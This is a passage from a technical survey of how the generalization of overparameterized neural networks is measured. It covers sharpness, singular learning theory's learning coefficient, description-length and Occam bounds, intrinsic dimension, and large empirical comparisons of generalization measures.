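One response is to measure how the loss reacts to relative changes in the weights. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) multiply each entry of the Hessian by the absolute values of the two corresponding weights. In the toy model, every entry then equals 1 at every solution, and the largest eigenvalue is 2 in all three rows of the table. They also measure the effect of finite changes by adding random noise to each weight in proportion to its magnitude and recording the average rise in loss.

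Other proposals adjust for scale differently. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) measures how evenly the Hessian's eigenvalues are spread after normalizing them to remove their overall size. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) uses two older measures, the Fisher-Rao norm and relative flatness, which reparametrization also leaves unchanged under suitable assumptions.

Rescaling is only one way to rewrite a network. Dinh and colleagues point out that any one-to-one change of parameters preserves the functions while altering the curvature. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) therefore measures distance with the Fisher information matrix, which describes how much the model's predicted probabilities change when the parameters do. The paper proves that the resulting sharpness stays the same under any smooth reparametrization that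 preserves the function. But as Dinh and colleagues had already noted, some directions in an overparameterized network's parameter space leave the function unchanged, so the matrix assigns them a length of zero and has no inverse.

Invariance removes one reason for a measure to fail, but it is not evidence that the measure works. *Rényi Sharpness* calls invariance necessary but not sufficient for a correlation with generalization. Establishing that correlation requires tests across many trained networks.

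### From curvature to volume

The Hessian is also an incomplete description of flat directions. If the loss rises as the fourth power of a parameter, the second derivative at the minimum is zero, although the parameter does affect the loss. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory deals with such cases by measuring how the volume of good solutions shrinks as the standard rises. Let V(ε) be the volume of parameter settings whose expected loss on new data is within ε of the minimum. For small ε,

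V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (log(1/ε))^(m − 1)

where c is a constant, λ is the learning coefficient and m, a whole number, is its multiplicity. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the good settings form a disc with area πε, so λ is 1. In general, p parameters that all curve the loss give λ = p/2. If the loss is w₁²w₂⁴, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, give λ = 1/4, because much more volume lies close to the minimum. When m is 1, λ is also the number of extra bits it takes to specify a region with half the error.

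This matters for Bayesian model selection because, with n examples, roughly the settings within 1/n of the minimum fit the data about as well as the best one. Their volume is proportional to n^(−λ), apart from the logarithmic factor, and its negative logarithm is λ log n. *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2019) writes out Watanabe's full result, which with the sign changed is

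−log(average likelihood) = −log(likelihood at the best parameters) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + bounded terms

On this scale, BIC's penalty is (p/2) log n, which assumes that the likelihood curves downward in every direction from its peak. Watanabe's λ replaces p/2. If the prior gives positive weight to the region around a best-fitting parameter, λ is at most p/2, and redundant parameters can make it much smaller.

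We can calculate λ for y = abx when the true function is zero, the inputs and the noise have variance 1, and a and b each lie between −1 and 1.

1. The expected loss exceeds its minimum by a²b²/2. It is therefore within ε of the minimum when |ab| is at most t, where t = √(2ε).

2. The good settings form a cross around the two axes, since either parameter can be large if the other is small. The area of the cross is 4t(1 + log(1/t)).

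3. Since t is proportional to √ε, the area shrinks as √ε × log(1/ε). So λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

At t = 0.01, the cross has an area of 0.22, whereas the good settings would form a disc of area 0.0003 if the loss were (a² + b²)/2. With 1,000 examples, BIC's penalty for the two parameters is 6.9, while Watanabe's terms come to 3.45 − 1.93 = 1.52.

When the true function is y = x, λ is also 1/2, but m is 1. The model has two parameters and one continuous symmetry, the rescaling of a against b, and λ is half the difference between these two counts. Graziani (2026), in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, proves a similar rule for polynomial networks: at certain points, λ is half the difference between the number of parameters and the dimension of the architecture's symmetry group. The rule holds at these points even though they are singular in the space of functions,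 where one would expect λ to be lower.

Exact values are otherwise rare. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) covers models with two parameters and lists a few larger families with known values, including deep linear networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives an upper bound for networks with one hidden layer and smooth activations.

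### A coefficient for one trained solution

The learning coefficient depends on the model class and the true function, so it is the same for every solution that training might find. Lau and colleagues define a local version by measuring volume only within a small ball around one minimum. They prove that smooth, invertible changes of variables leave this local coefficient unchanged, so Dinh and colleagues' rescaling does not affect it. In the toy model, the local coefficient is 1/2 at all three solutions in the sharpness table.

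According to *Patterning* (2026), this coefficient determines which of several solutions with equal loss the Bayesian posterior favors. When the losses differ, the posterior favors the solution with the lower sum of n times the loss and λ log n. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.001 higher than another but a coefficient 5 lower. With 50,000 examples, its higher loss adds 50 to the sum and its lower coefficient subtracts 54, so the posterior favors this simpler solution. With 100,000 examples, the figures are 100 and 58, so the posterior favors the solution that fits better. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to delayed generalization. But the theorem is about the posterior, and SGD need not choose between solutions in the same way.

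Nobody can calculate the volume directly for a large network. Lau and colleagues estimate the coefficient by sampling, with a method based on Watanabe's *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012):

1. Start at the trained parameters, w*, and take small training steps with added random noise, so that the parameters wander through the surrounding region. This procedure is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics.

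2. Add a pull toward w* of strength γ to keep the parameters from drifting to another minimum.

3. Record the average training loss along the way, and compute

estimated λ = (n/log n) × (average loss − loss at w*)

If n is 50,000 and the average loss is 0.02 higher than at w*, the estimate is 92, which corresponds to 185 ordinary parameters.

Lau and colleagues checked the method on deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices together with no nonlinear function between them. The exact coefficients for these networks are known from theory, and the estimates matched them closely in networks with up to 100 million parameters. They then trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with different settings. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each went with lower estimates and higher test accuracy, even though the parameter count stayed the same and most of the networks reached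 a training loss of zero. A measure of learned complexity should make this kind of distinction, but the true coefficients of ResNets are unknown, so only the relative values of the estimates are meaningful.

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) applies the approach to Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and relates the coefficient to how far the weights can be compressed.

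The sampling procedure has no guarantee of convergence, as *Exact Algebraic Computation* notes, and its settings take a lot of work to tune when the right answer is unknown. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) explains that γ is hard to choose because the sampled region has to be large enough to capture the volume around the minimum but small enough to exclude neighboring minima. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes measuring the local volume itself, which takes a small number of samples instead of many passes through the data.

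Even perfect sampling can give an estimate far from λ. For y = abx with a true function of zero, we can average the expected loss exactly over the square of allowed values of a and b. The estimate is 0.34 for n = 1,000 and 0.42 for n = 1,000,000, while λ is 0.5. The logarithmic factor in the volume causes the difference, which disappears very slowly as n grows.

### Back to the raw count

In the noise-fitting example, the expected loss on new data exceeds its minimum by half the squared length of the coefficient vector. This loss curves equally in all p directions, so no parameter is redundant and the learning coefficient λ is exactly p/2. Any linear regression whose features have a full-rank covariance matrix also has λ = p/2. In these models, 2λ is the parameter count, so it keeps rising through the second descent.

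This result is correct in the limit that Watanabe's expansion describes, where the model is fixed and n goes to infinity. In a regression on 1,000 independent features, enough data will determine all 1,000 coefficients, and BIC's penalty is the right one. But 100 examples determine only 100 directions in coefficient space.

The sampling estimate uses the training loss, so it gives a different answer. For a quadratic loss, we can work out the average in step 3 exactly:

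estimated λ = ½ × [h₁/(h₁ + γ log n) + h₂/(h₂ + γ log n) + …]

This is half of MacKay's effective dimension, with α = γ log n. The two approaches therefore coincide in linear regression, and the estimate inherits Curth and colleagues' objection:

| Parameters | Learning coefficient | Sampling estimate, very weak pull | Sampling estimate, γ = 2.17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 25 | 21 |
| 90 | 45 | 45 | 34 |
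| 110 | 55 | 50 | 38 |
| 200 | 100 | 50 | 46 |
| 1000 | 500 | 50 | 49 |

Neither the coefficient nor the estimate falls as the model improves from p = 110 to p = 1000. Each also has the same value for every exact fit, including the one that starts from the random vector.

The example also makes low estimates for neural networks harder to interpret. A network with ten outputs that fits 50,000 images exactly under squared loss has at most 500,000 curved directions at its solution, however many parameters it has. An estimate far below p/2 could mean that the architecture makes many parameters redundant or that the training set is too small to determine them. Repeating the estimate with more data would help to distinguish these explanations, because directions that were flat only for lack of data would begin to raise the estimate, while those that were flat because of redundancy would not.

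## Is a trained model's shortest description a better measure?

A parameter that can vary widely without raising the loss doesn't need a precise value, so flat solutions take fewer bits to write down. The principle of minimum description length (MDL), which comes from the information theorist Jorma Rissanen, uses the number of bits as the measure of complexity. It selects the model with the shortest total code:

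total length = bits for the model + bits for the data, given the model

Any model that assigns probabilities to data can be used to encode the data. An outcome with probability q takes log₂(1/q) bits, so an outcome with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits. A more elaborate model usually predicts the training data better, so the data take fewer bits to encode, but the model itself takes more bits to describe.

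In classical settings, the length of a model's shortest description is roughly proportional to its parameter count. Since n examples determine each parameter only to a precision of about 1/√n, recording each one takes about ½ log₂ n bits, or 3.3 bits for 100 examples. According to *Revisiting minimum description length complexity in overparameterized models* (Dwivedi, Singh and colleagues, 2020), this two-part version of MDL is equivalent to BIC.

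The number of parameters is a good measure of a model's description length only if each parameter has to be recorded separately. Before training, a network with a billion random weights has a very short description, because its architecture and the seed of the random-number generator determine every weight. Training adds information from the data, but possibly much less than the weights could hold.

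### Description length in linear regression

A more refined code gives each possible list of labels a probability proportional to its likelihood under the parameters that fit it best. To get these probabilities, we divide each likelihood by the total over all possible lists. In overparameterized regression this total is infinite, because every list has coefficients that fit it perfectly.

Dwivedi and colleagues make the total finite by multiplying the likelihood by a factor that shrinks as the coefficients grow, as in ridge regression. Each principal direction of the training inputs gets its own penalty. Their measure, MDL-COMP, adds two costs per example. One is the redundancy, the expected extra length of the best ridge code compared with a code based on the true distribution. The other is the cost of recording the penalties. For a linear model with Gaussian noise,

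redundancy = (1/2n) × sum of log(1 + ρᵢwᵢ²/σ²)

MDL-COMP = (1/2n) × sum of log(ρᵢ + σ²/wᵢ²)

where ρᵢ is the i-th eigenvalue of XᵀX, wᵢ is the true coefficient along that direction, and the sums cover the smaller of n and p directions. Natural logarithms give lengths in nats, each worth 1.44 bits. With σ² = 1, a direction with ρ = 100 and w = 0.2 adds ½ log 5, or 0.80 nats, to the total redundancy of the dataset.

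For independent features of equal variance, Dwivedi and colleagues find that MDL-COMP grows roughly linearly with p when p is below n, but only like log p when p is above n. The logarithmic growth comes from recording the penalties, while the redundancy itself levels off. When a signal of fixed size is spread over more directions, each wᵢ² shrinks like 1/p, so the best penalty, σ²/wᵢ², grows with p and takes a longer code to record. MDL-COMP leaves out the code length needed to record the penalties to a fixed resolution. When p is below n, including it would add (p/2n) log n, which is BIC's penalty per example.

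In the noise-fitting example, the true coefficients are zero, so the best ridge code uses an infinite penalty, ignores the features, and has a redundancy of 0 at all five sizes. That value is correct for a perfectly tuned method, but it does not describe the minimum-norm solution, whose excess test error is 11.1 at p = 110 and 0.11 at p = 1000.

MDL-COMP depends on the unknown true coefficients, so Dwivedi and colleagues also propose a practical version for choosing a single ridge penalty λ. It selects the λ that minimizes

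(RSS + λ × squared length of the coefficients)/(2σ²) + ½ × sum of log(1 + ρᵢ/λ)

A small λ improves the fit but raises the last term. This rule needs one fit per candidate λ, while k-fold cross-validation needs k. On 19 real datasets, models chosen by this rule tended to predict better than those chosen by cross-validation when there were few examples per feature, and the advantage shrank as the number of examples grew. On brain scans of people watching films, the two methods performed about equally well.

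In simulations by Dwivedi and colleagues, ridge models tuned either way had U-shaped error curves. The error of minimum-norm regression still peaked when plotted against MDL-COMP, because MDL-COMP never falls as p grows. They therefore suggest that double descent comes from a poor fitting method, although they also consider the parameter count an unjustified measure.

### Training in a random subspace

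For neural networks, one way to get a short description is to limit how many numbers training can adjust. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, fixed a random starting vector θ₀ and a random matrix P with d columns, then trained only the d numbers in z:

network weights = θ₀ + Pz

"Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes" (Li et al., 2018) restricts training to a random d-dimensional subspace of the parameters. It defines the intrinsic dimension as the smallest d at which the network reaches 90% of the accuracy of ordinary training. One test problem had 1,000 parameters in ten groups of 100, and required the first group to sum to 1, the second to 2, and so on up to 10. Training succeeded once d reached 10, which is the number of constraints.

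A fully connected network with 199,210 weights needed only about 750 dimensions on MNIST, and a convolutional network with 44,426 weights needed 290. Across 20 fully connected networks of different widths and depths, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24 but the intrinsic dimension by only 1.33, so almost every extra weight was redundant for reaching the 90% threshold. That threshold is lenient on MNIST, however. When Li and colleagues required the full accuracy of ordinary training, the intrinsic dimension varied widely and sometimes came close to the full number of weights.

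Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, turned this experiment into a mathematical definition. The intrinsic dimension of a set of solutions is the smallest d for which a random d-dimensional plane meets the set with probability one. For a flat set, it equals p minus the dimension of the set. This gives the following values in the noise-fitting example:

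| Parameters | Intrinsic dimension, all best fits | Intrinsic dimension, minimum-norm solution only |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 110 | 100 | 110 |
| 200 | 100 | 200 |
| 1000 | 100 | 1000 |

The first version matches Efron's degrees of freedom and the second matches the parameter count, so neither falls during the second descent. As the second version illustrates, every bounded set of solutions has intrinsic dimension p, because a random plane of lower dimension can miss it. Araya and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and suggest requiring the plane to meet the set only with high probability, or to come close to it.

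The definition is more informative when a network learns a function that a smaller network could represent. Suppose a network with one hidden layer of M ReLU units and D inputs learns from unlimited data generated by a similar network with R units. For D of at least 5, Araya and colleagues prove that

R(D − 2) + M ≤ intrinsic dimension ≤ R(D + 1) + M

With D = 10, R = 20 and M = 100, the network has 1,200 parameters but an intrinsic dimension between 260 and 320. Doubling M doubles the number of parameters but raises both limits by only 100. Unlike VC dimension, intrinsic dimension depends on the function being learned.

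In experiments with 10 inputs, the dimension at which training succeeded was within these limits. With 30 or 50 inputs, it was above the upper limit. The limits concern whether a solution exists in the subspace, but gradient descent may fail to find it.

### From a short code to a small gap

A short description is useful for prediction because of a theorem known as the Occam bound. It has a short proof for errors between 0 and 1:

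1. Take a single model chosen before seeing the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its test error exceeds its training error by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²).

2. Training chooses a model after seeing the data, so the guarantee must cover all candidates at once. Give each one a code before seeing the data, with no code forming the beginning of another. If K is the length of a model's code in bits, the sum of 2^(−K) over all the models is at most 1.

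3. Allow each model a failure probability of δ × 2^(−K). The probability that the guarantee fails for any model is then at most δ.

4. Set e^(−2nt²) equal to δ × 2^(−K) and solve for t. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

test error − training error ≤ √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n))

The number of parameters does not appear in the theorem. It works because at most 2^K models can have codes of K bits, which limits how many chances there are to fit the data by luck.

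For Li and colleagues' MNIST network, with n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05, recording all 199,210 weights at 32 bits each takes 6.4 million bits. The bound on the gap between training and test error is then 6.07, which is useless because the gap cannot exceed 1. Recording only the 750 trained numbers and the random seeds takes about 24,000 bits and lowers the bound to 0.37. If the network had a training error of 10%, its test error would be at most 47%, compared with 90% for guessing. Rounding the 750 numbers to 8 bits each would lower the bound to 0.19, but the training error would then have to be measured on the rounded network.

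Description length can also distinguish true labels from random ones. There are 10^50,000 ways to label the CIFAR-10 training set, so a network that reproduces a typical random labelling needs a code of about 166,000 bits, even with the best compression. The Occam bound on its test error rate is then 1.07, which correctly guarantees nothing, since an error rate can't exceed 1. A network that fits the true labels can have a much shorter code.

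### From image classifiers to language models

PAC-Bayes bounds save bits by not specifying the parameters exactly. We choose a distribution P over parameters before seeing the data and another, Q, afterwards. The bound applies to the average error of networks drawn from Q, and K ln 2 is replaced by the Kullback-Leibler divergence from P to Q, which measures how far Q differs from P. If P is uniform between 0 and 1 and Q is uniform on an interval of width 1/8 within that range, the divergence is ln 8, or 3 bits. If an interval of width 1/2 works equally well, the divergence is only ln 2, or 1 bit.

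Li and Xu apply a similar idea to the trained network. An exact setting of continuous parameters usually has probability zero under P, which would make its code infinitely long, so they replace the code length with the negative logarithm of the probability that P assigns to a small region around the network.

According to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025), Dziugaite and Roy obtained a non-vacuous bound (one below 100% error) for a neural network in 2017 by searching for the distribution Q that minimized the bound. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) then used standard compression methods to obtain such a bound for image classifiers trained on more than a million images, but called the result "far from tight". The paper estimates that a sharp bound for a network with 90% training accuracy and 70% test accuracy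 would require compressing it to 30 KiB, about a tenth of the size achieved. The Occam formula limits the gap between training and test accuracy to about 26 percentage points at 30 KiB and about 82 at 300 KiB.

In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues combined compression with training in random subspaces. They showed that, with 95% probability, a network with millions of parameters had a test error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. Their bound for MobileViT on ImageNet was 40.9%. Past the interpolation threshold, larger networks fitted the training data about equally well but compressed further, so the bounds fell along with the test error in the second descent.

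*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first non-vacuous bounds for these models, treating each document as one training example. Language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, so the method had to compress them more than a hundredfold, and the compressed models wrote poor text. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) instead counted each token, a word or part of a word, as an example. This gave far more examples, so the models needed less compression, and the bounds covered models with up to 70 billion parameters.

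Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, studied Pythia language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, using checkpoints with about 20 training tokens per parameter. They rounded the weights to 4 bits each. The main term in their bound on the gap is

(parameters/tokens) × bits per parameter × ln 2 × ln(vocabulary size)

In an example with 3 bits per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the whole bound on the gap is about 1.8 nats per token. The training loss is about 2 nats per token, and random guessing would give a loss of about 11 nats.

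Larger Pythia models had better bounds because their training loss was lower, their loss varied less between tokens, and rounding their weights did less damage. The main term of the bound did not improve, since it is constant when bits per parameter and tokens per parameter are fixed. The 12-billion-parameter model is missing from the comparison because its weights could not be rounded successfully. For these models, which are not overparameterized, the measured description length is just the parameter count multiplied by 4.

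Finzi and colleagues also estimate the information in a model without counting parameters. Suppose a sender and a receiver train identical copies of the network, and the sender encodes each new token with its current copy. The total code length is the sum of the losses during training, and at the end the receiver has the data and the model. Subtracting the code length of the data under the final model gives an estimate of the information in the model. If the loss averages 4 nats per token during training and the final model's loss is 3, the model holds about 1 nat per training token.

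For the Pythia models, this estimate grew roughly as the square root of the number of parameters, so a model 100 times larger held about 10 times as much information. The training data grew in proportion to model size, so the information per token fell. The resulting bounds are looser than the 4-bit ones at the sizes tested, but Finzi and colleagues expect the estimate to fall below the 4-bit count at around 20 to 30 billion parameters. The estimate is not a strict upper bound, because the data's code length under the final model only approximates its shortest possible code length.

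### Wilson's case that nothing needs rethinking

Andrew Gordon Wilson argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that Occam bounds make the generalization of overparameterized networks unsurprising. The penalty in an Occam bound depends only on the code length of the trained model, so the model class can be arbitrarily large. Rademacher complexity and VC dimension, by contrast, increase with the class's ability to fit noise. Computing an Occam bound takes little more than the model's training loss and compressed file size.

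Wilson's simplest example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that increases with the degree of each term. It fits simple data mostly with low-degree terms and uses higher ones only when needed, but it can also fit pure noise exactly. He calls this a soft inductive bias, a preference for some solutions that does not rule out the others. A Gaussian process, a much older kind of model, can also fit partly random CIFAR-10 labels and still generalize, as neural networks do in the same experiments.

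The argument refutes the claim that established theory cannot accommodate these results, but it explains less about why training finds compressible networks. Wilson regards the stronger compression bias of larger networks as an open question. His account of double descent in linear regression is weaker than the general argument because it relies on the effective dimension of the Hessian, which Curth and colleagues argued cannot explain the phenomenon.

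### What a short code leaves unexplained

A description length depends on the code. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) points out that any predictor corresponds to some description length function, and so has some bias toward simplicity. The claim that networks prefer simple functions therefore means little until we specify the code. The Occam bound holds for any code fixed in advance, even one that gives short descriptions to functions people would consider complicated. A poor choice of code only makes the bound loose.

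The size of a compressed file is only an upper limit on the length of the shortest possible description, known as Kolmogorov complexity, which no algorithm can compute. That limit is enough for a valid generalization bound. It is less suitable for comparing two networks, since one file may be smaller only because the compression method suits that network better.

The guarantee also covers only the model that the code describes. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* objects that most of these bounds apply to compressed or randomized networks, not the original ones. For example, Finzi and colleagues' bound applies to a model with rounded weights whose predictions are mixed with a small amount of random guessing. This matters less when people use the rounded model, as they often do to save memory. Their bound also covers only next-token prediction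 in contexts from the training text, not performance on entirely new documents.

Even a valid bound for the right model may not explain why that model generalizes. Adding tiny random changes to every weight can make a network almost impossible to compress exactly, but its predictions barely change and its error stays low.

In the noise-fitting example, models with descriptions of about the same length can have very different test errors. If the training inputs are known, the 100 labels are enough to specify the minimum-norm solution at p = 110, 200 or 1000, so all three solutions have descriptions of about the same length. Starting SGD from the random vector adds only the vector's seed, perhaps 32 bits, to the description, but raises the excess test error at p = 1000 from 0.11 to 9.11.

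## Which measures predict generalization when tested on many trained networks?

Researchers who propose a measure usually test it on a small set of networks that differ in one respect, such as width or the share of random labels. The measure can pass such a test by chance, or because it tracks the one property that varied. Several groups have therefore computed many measures on the same large collection of networks and checked how well each measure ranks the networks by generalization gap.

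### How the tests work

Later studies followed the approach of Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They varied seven settings of a convolutional image classifier: depth, width, batch size, learning rate, optimizer, weight decay (a penalty on squared weights) and dropout (randomly switching off units during training). They used three values for each setting and trained a network on CIFAR-10 for each of the 2,187 combinations. Including repeats and a second dataset, SVHN, they trained more than 10,000 networks and tested about 40 measures.

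Jiang and colleagues trained every network until its cross-entropy loss reached about 0.01, rather than for a fixed number of epochs. With a fixed number, some networks would have fitted the training data more closely than others, and the training loss alone could have predicted much of the generalization gap. They left out data augmentation (random changes to the training images) for a similar reason. Augmentation improves generalization but often keeps the loss above 0.01, so a measure could have predicted generalization well just by correlating with the higher loss.

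They scored each measure with Kendall's rank correlation, which compares every pair of networks. A pair counts +1 if the network with the higher measure also has the larger generalization gap and −1 if it has the smaller one, and the correlation is the average over all pairs. Suppose four networks have gaps of 5, 8, 10 and 14 points, and a measure gives them 1, 3, 2 and 4. Five of the six pairs agree and one disagrees, so the correlation is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A perfect ordering scores 1, a reversed one −1 and an unrelated one about 0. Because only the order matters, a bound can score 1 even if it is too large to guarantee anything.

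In the noise-fitting example, the equal-loss rule leaves only the three interpolating models to compare. Their gap shrinks as p rises from 110 to 1000, so the parameter count scores −1 and the squared norm scores 1. Efron's degrees of freedom score 0 because all three models tie. The intrinsic random-X degrees of freedom also score 1, but only because they are calculated from the gap. Three models are too few for a real test, since a random ranking is correct one time in six.

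A single correlation over all networks can still be misleading. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure that depends only on depth, and ranks networks of equal depth at random, would score 0.36 in their collection. They therefore also compared networks that differ in only one setting, averaged the correlations for each setting, and then averaged across the seven settings. The depth-only measure scores 0.11 by this second method.

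### Norm measures that pointed the wrong way

The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results. A positive score means that higher values of the measure go with larger generalization gaps, as they should for a complexity measure.

| Measure | All pairs | Average over settings | Depth only | Dropout only | Learning rate only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | −0.18 | −0.15 | −0.91 | 0 | 0 |
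| Parameter norm | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.33 | −0.52 | 0.17 |
| Distance from starting weights | −0.26 | −0.34 | 0.53 | −0.83 | −0.72 |
| Spectral complexity | −0.54 | −0.43 | −0.91 | −0.76 | −0.67 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| 1/margin | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.76 | −0.59 | 0.23 |
| Sharpness bound | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.82 | −0.36 | 0.72 |
| Sharpness relative to weight size | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
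| True gap plus random noise | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Only depth and width can change the parameter count, and in both cases larger networks had smaller generalization gaps. Spectral complexity did worse, with a negative score for all seven settings. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky had found that this kind of measure rises and falls with the gap when the labels change from true to random, but among ordinary networks trained on true labels, spectral complexity mostly ranked the gaps in the wrong order.

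Dropout accounts for part of the failure. More dropout usually reduces the generalization gap, but in this experiment the networks trained with more dropout also tended to have larger norms, so larger norms accompanied better generalization. This is consistent with the theorem behind spectral complexity, which only sets an upper bound on the gap.

A measure's score can also depend on how its formula treats depth. Jiang and colleagues tested a product and a sum based on the layers' Frobenius norms. The product scored −0.91 for depth and the sum scored 0.91, but their scores for the other six settings were identical. The difference in depth scores alone raised the average from 0.12 to 0.38. The path norm's overall score of 0.37 is about what a measure of depth alone would get, but its average of 0.31 shows that it reflects more than depth.

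Sharpness did best. The leading version finds the largest worst-case change to the weights, relative to their size, that keeps the training error within 10%, and takes the reciprocal. Its score was positive for every setting, and its average on SVHN was also 0.52. For comparison, the last row of the table shows the scores for the true gap with added random noise that has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Sharpness matched this noisy gap when one setting changed at a time but scored much lower over all pairs.

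### Looking at the worst case

Averages can hide cases in which a measure always fails. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) tested 24 measures for such failures on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Each comparison changed one setting, for example from three layers to four, and kept the rest fixed. The researchers trained ten networks with each value of that setting and recorded how often a measure ranked the two values in the wrong order, ignoring differences in the generalization gap too small to distinguish from noise.

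Every measure had at least one comparison in which it was wrong for all the networks. By this criterion, none beat a coin toss. The criterion is severe, since one odd comparison among hundreds is enough to fail, and some measures did well in about 90% of comparisons. The breakdown by setting is more informative:

- **Training set size.** Most measures correctly fell as the training set grew. Some based on Frobenius norms rose instead, mainly in shallow, narrow networks.
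- **Depth.** Many measures failed in most comparisons. One based on sharpness worked when depth rose from three layers to four but failed completely from four to five.
- **Width.** Only 328 of 4,000 comparisons had a difference in the gap larger than the noise, and every measure failed badly in at least some of them.
- **Learning rate.** Norm-based measures did better than the others.

Dziugaite and colleagues' results for depth and learning rate differ from those of Jiang and colleagues, who found several measures that predicted the effect of depth on CIFAR-10. Dziugaite and colleagues found none whose average was much better than chance. They point out that most of the earlier networks used dropout and theirs did not, that the two studies used different ranges of settings, and that the earlier study did not filter out noise. A measure's rank in these tests therefore depends on which networks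 the experimenters choose to train.

### A competition on unseen tasks

A fairer test uses networks that a measure's designers have never seen, as the Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning competition did at the NeurIPS conference in 2020. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (Mouton, 2024) reports that the competition used 550 convolutional networks across eight tasks. Entrants developed their measures on four tasks, and the organizers ranked the measures on the other four. All the networks had a training accuracy of about 99% or more.

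The organizers scored each measure by conditional mutual information. This is how much knowing which of two networks has the higher value of the measure helps us predict which has the larger generalization gap, when we already know two of their training settings. They took the lowest value over all choices of two settings and multiplied it by 100. If both orders are equally common, a measure that ranks 77% of pairs correctly for every choice of settings scores about 23. A measure that ranked every pair backwards would score 100, because the direction does not count.

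The winners, Natekar and Sharma (2020), describe their entry in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*. They multiplied two quantities. The first compares the spread of the network's internal features within each class to the distance between classes. The second is the network's error rate on images made by averaging two training images of the same class. Their other entries measured margins on altered training images, using the network's internal features instead of its outputs.

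| Entry | Average score, development tasks | Average score, final tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Feature scatter × error on averaged images (winner) | 19.9 | 22.9 |
| Margin on averaged images | 31.6 | 13.9 |
| Margin on augmented images | 30.1 | 9.3 |
| Robustness to image changes (runner-up) | 39.0 | 10.2 |

Three of the four entries lost more than half their score on the final tasks because their measures had overfitted the development tasks. Even the winner's scores on the final tasks ranged from 9 to 44. Scores also depended heavily on design choices. On the CIFAR-10 task, computing feature scatter at a layer chosen with knowledge of the architectures raised its score from 1.8 to 25.2.

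Older measures did poorly on the two tasks where Natekar and Sharma tested them. Sharpness scored 1.8 on CIFAR-10 and 15.9 on SVHN, the product of spectral norms divided by the margin scored 1.5 and 5.1, and the VC dimension scored 0 on both.

The successful entries predict generalization partly by imitating a test set. An error rate on averaged or augmented images is an error rate on new data, even if the data are artificial. One later entry used an image-generating network to produce a whole artificial test set. Mouton notes that this method predicts generalization well but doesn't link it to any property of the trained network. The method can help someone choose a model, but it is not a measure of complexity.

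### Which margin predicts generalization?

Mouton used the competition's networks to find out why margins predict generalization in some cases and fail to in others. The margin here is the distance an input or its internal features must move before the predicted class changes. Researchers usually approximate it by dividing the difference between two class scores by the length of that difference's gradient. If the scores differ by 2 and the gradient has length 4, the distance is about 0.5.

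Margins measured on the input images generally did not predict generalization. Margins measured on internal features predicted it better but still failed in many cases. Noise in the training set also affects the margins, and wrong labels affect them differently than corrupted images do.

An ordinary input margin measures the distance to the class boundary in any direction, including directions in which real images hardly vary. Mouton's constrained margin measures it only along the directions in which the training images vary most. It was generally more predictive of generalization than all the other margin measures and also outperformed other recent complexity measures on the benchmark. The study covers only small images and networks with at most 12 layers, so it is not known whether the advantage extends to larger models.

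### Sharpness and complexity together

Cheng and colleagues (2026) suspected that earlier tests did badly because they reduced each network to a single number. Jiang and colleagues' sharpness bound, for example, combines sharpness and the weight norm in one fixed formula, and leaving out the norm hardly changed its score. Cheng and colleagues kept the two factors separate. They paired each of four sharpness measures with each of four complexity measures, giving 16 pairs, and compared two networks only when one was lower on both measures in a pair. That network should have the smaller generalization gap, and the contradiction rate is the share of these cases in which it does not.

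Two of the sharpness measures use the weight-adjusted Hessian described earlier, which covers only infinitesimal changes to the weights, and two use larger changes. The complexity measures are the parameter norm, the path norm, the product of spectral norms and a new measure called the function norm. The function norm is the overall size of the network's class scores on a fixed set of inputs, after subtracting the average score for each input. It depends only on the network's outputs, so changing the weights without changing the outputs leaves it the same.

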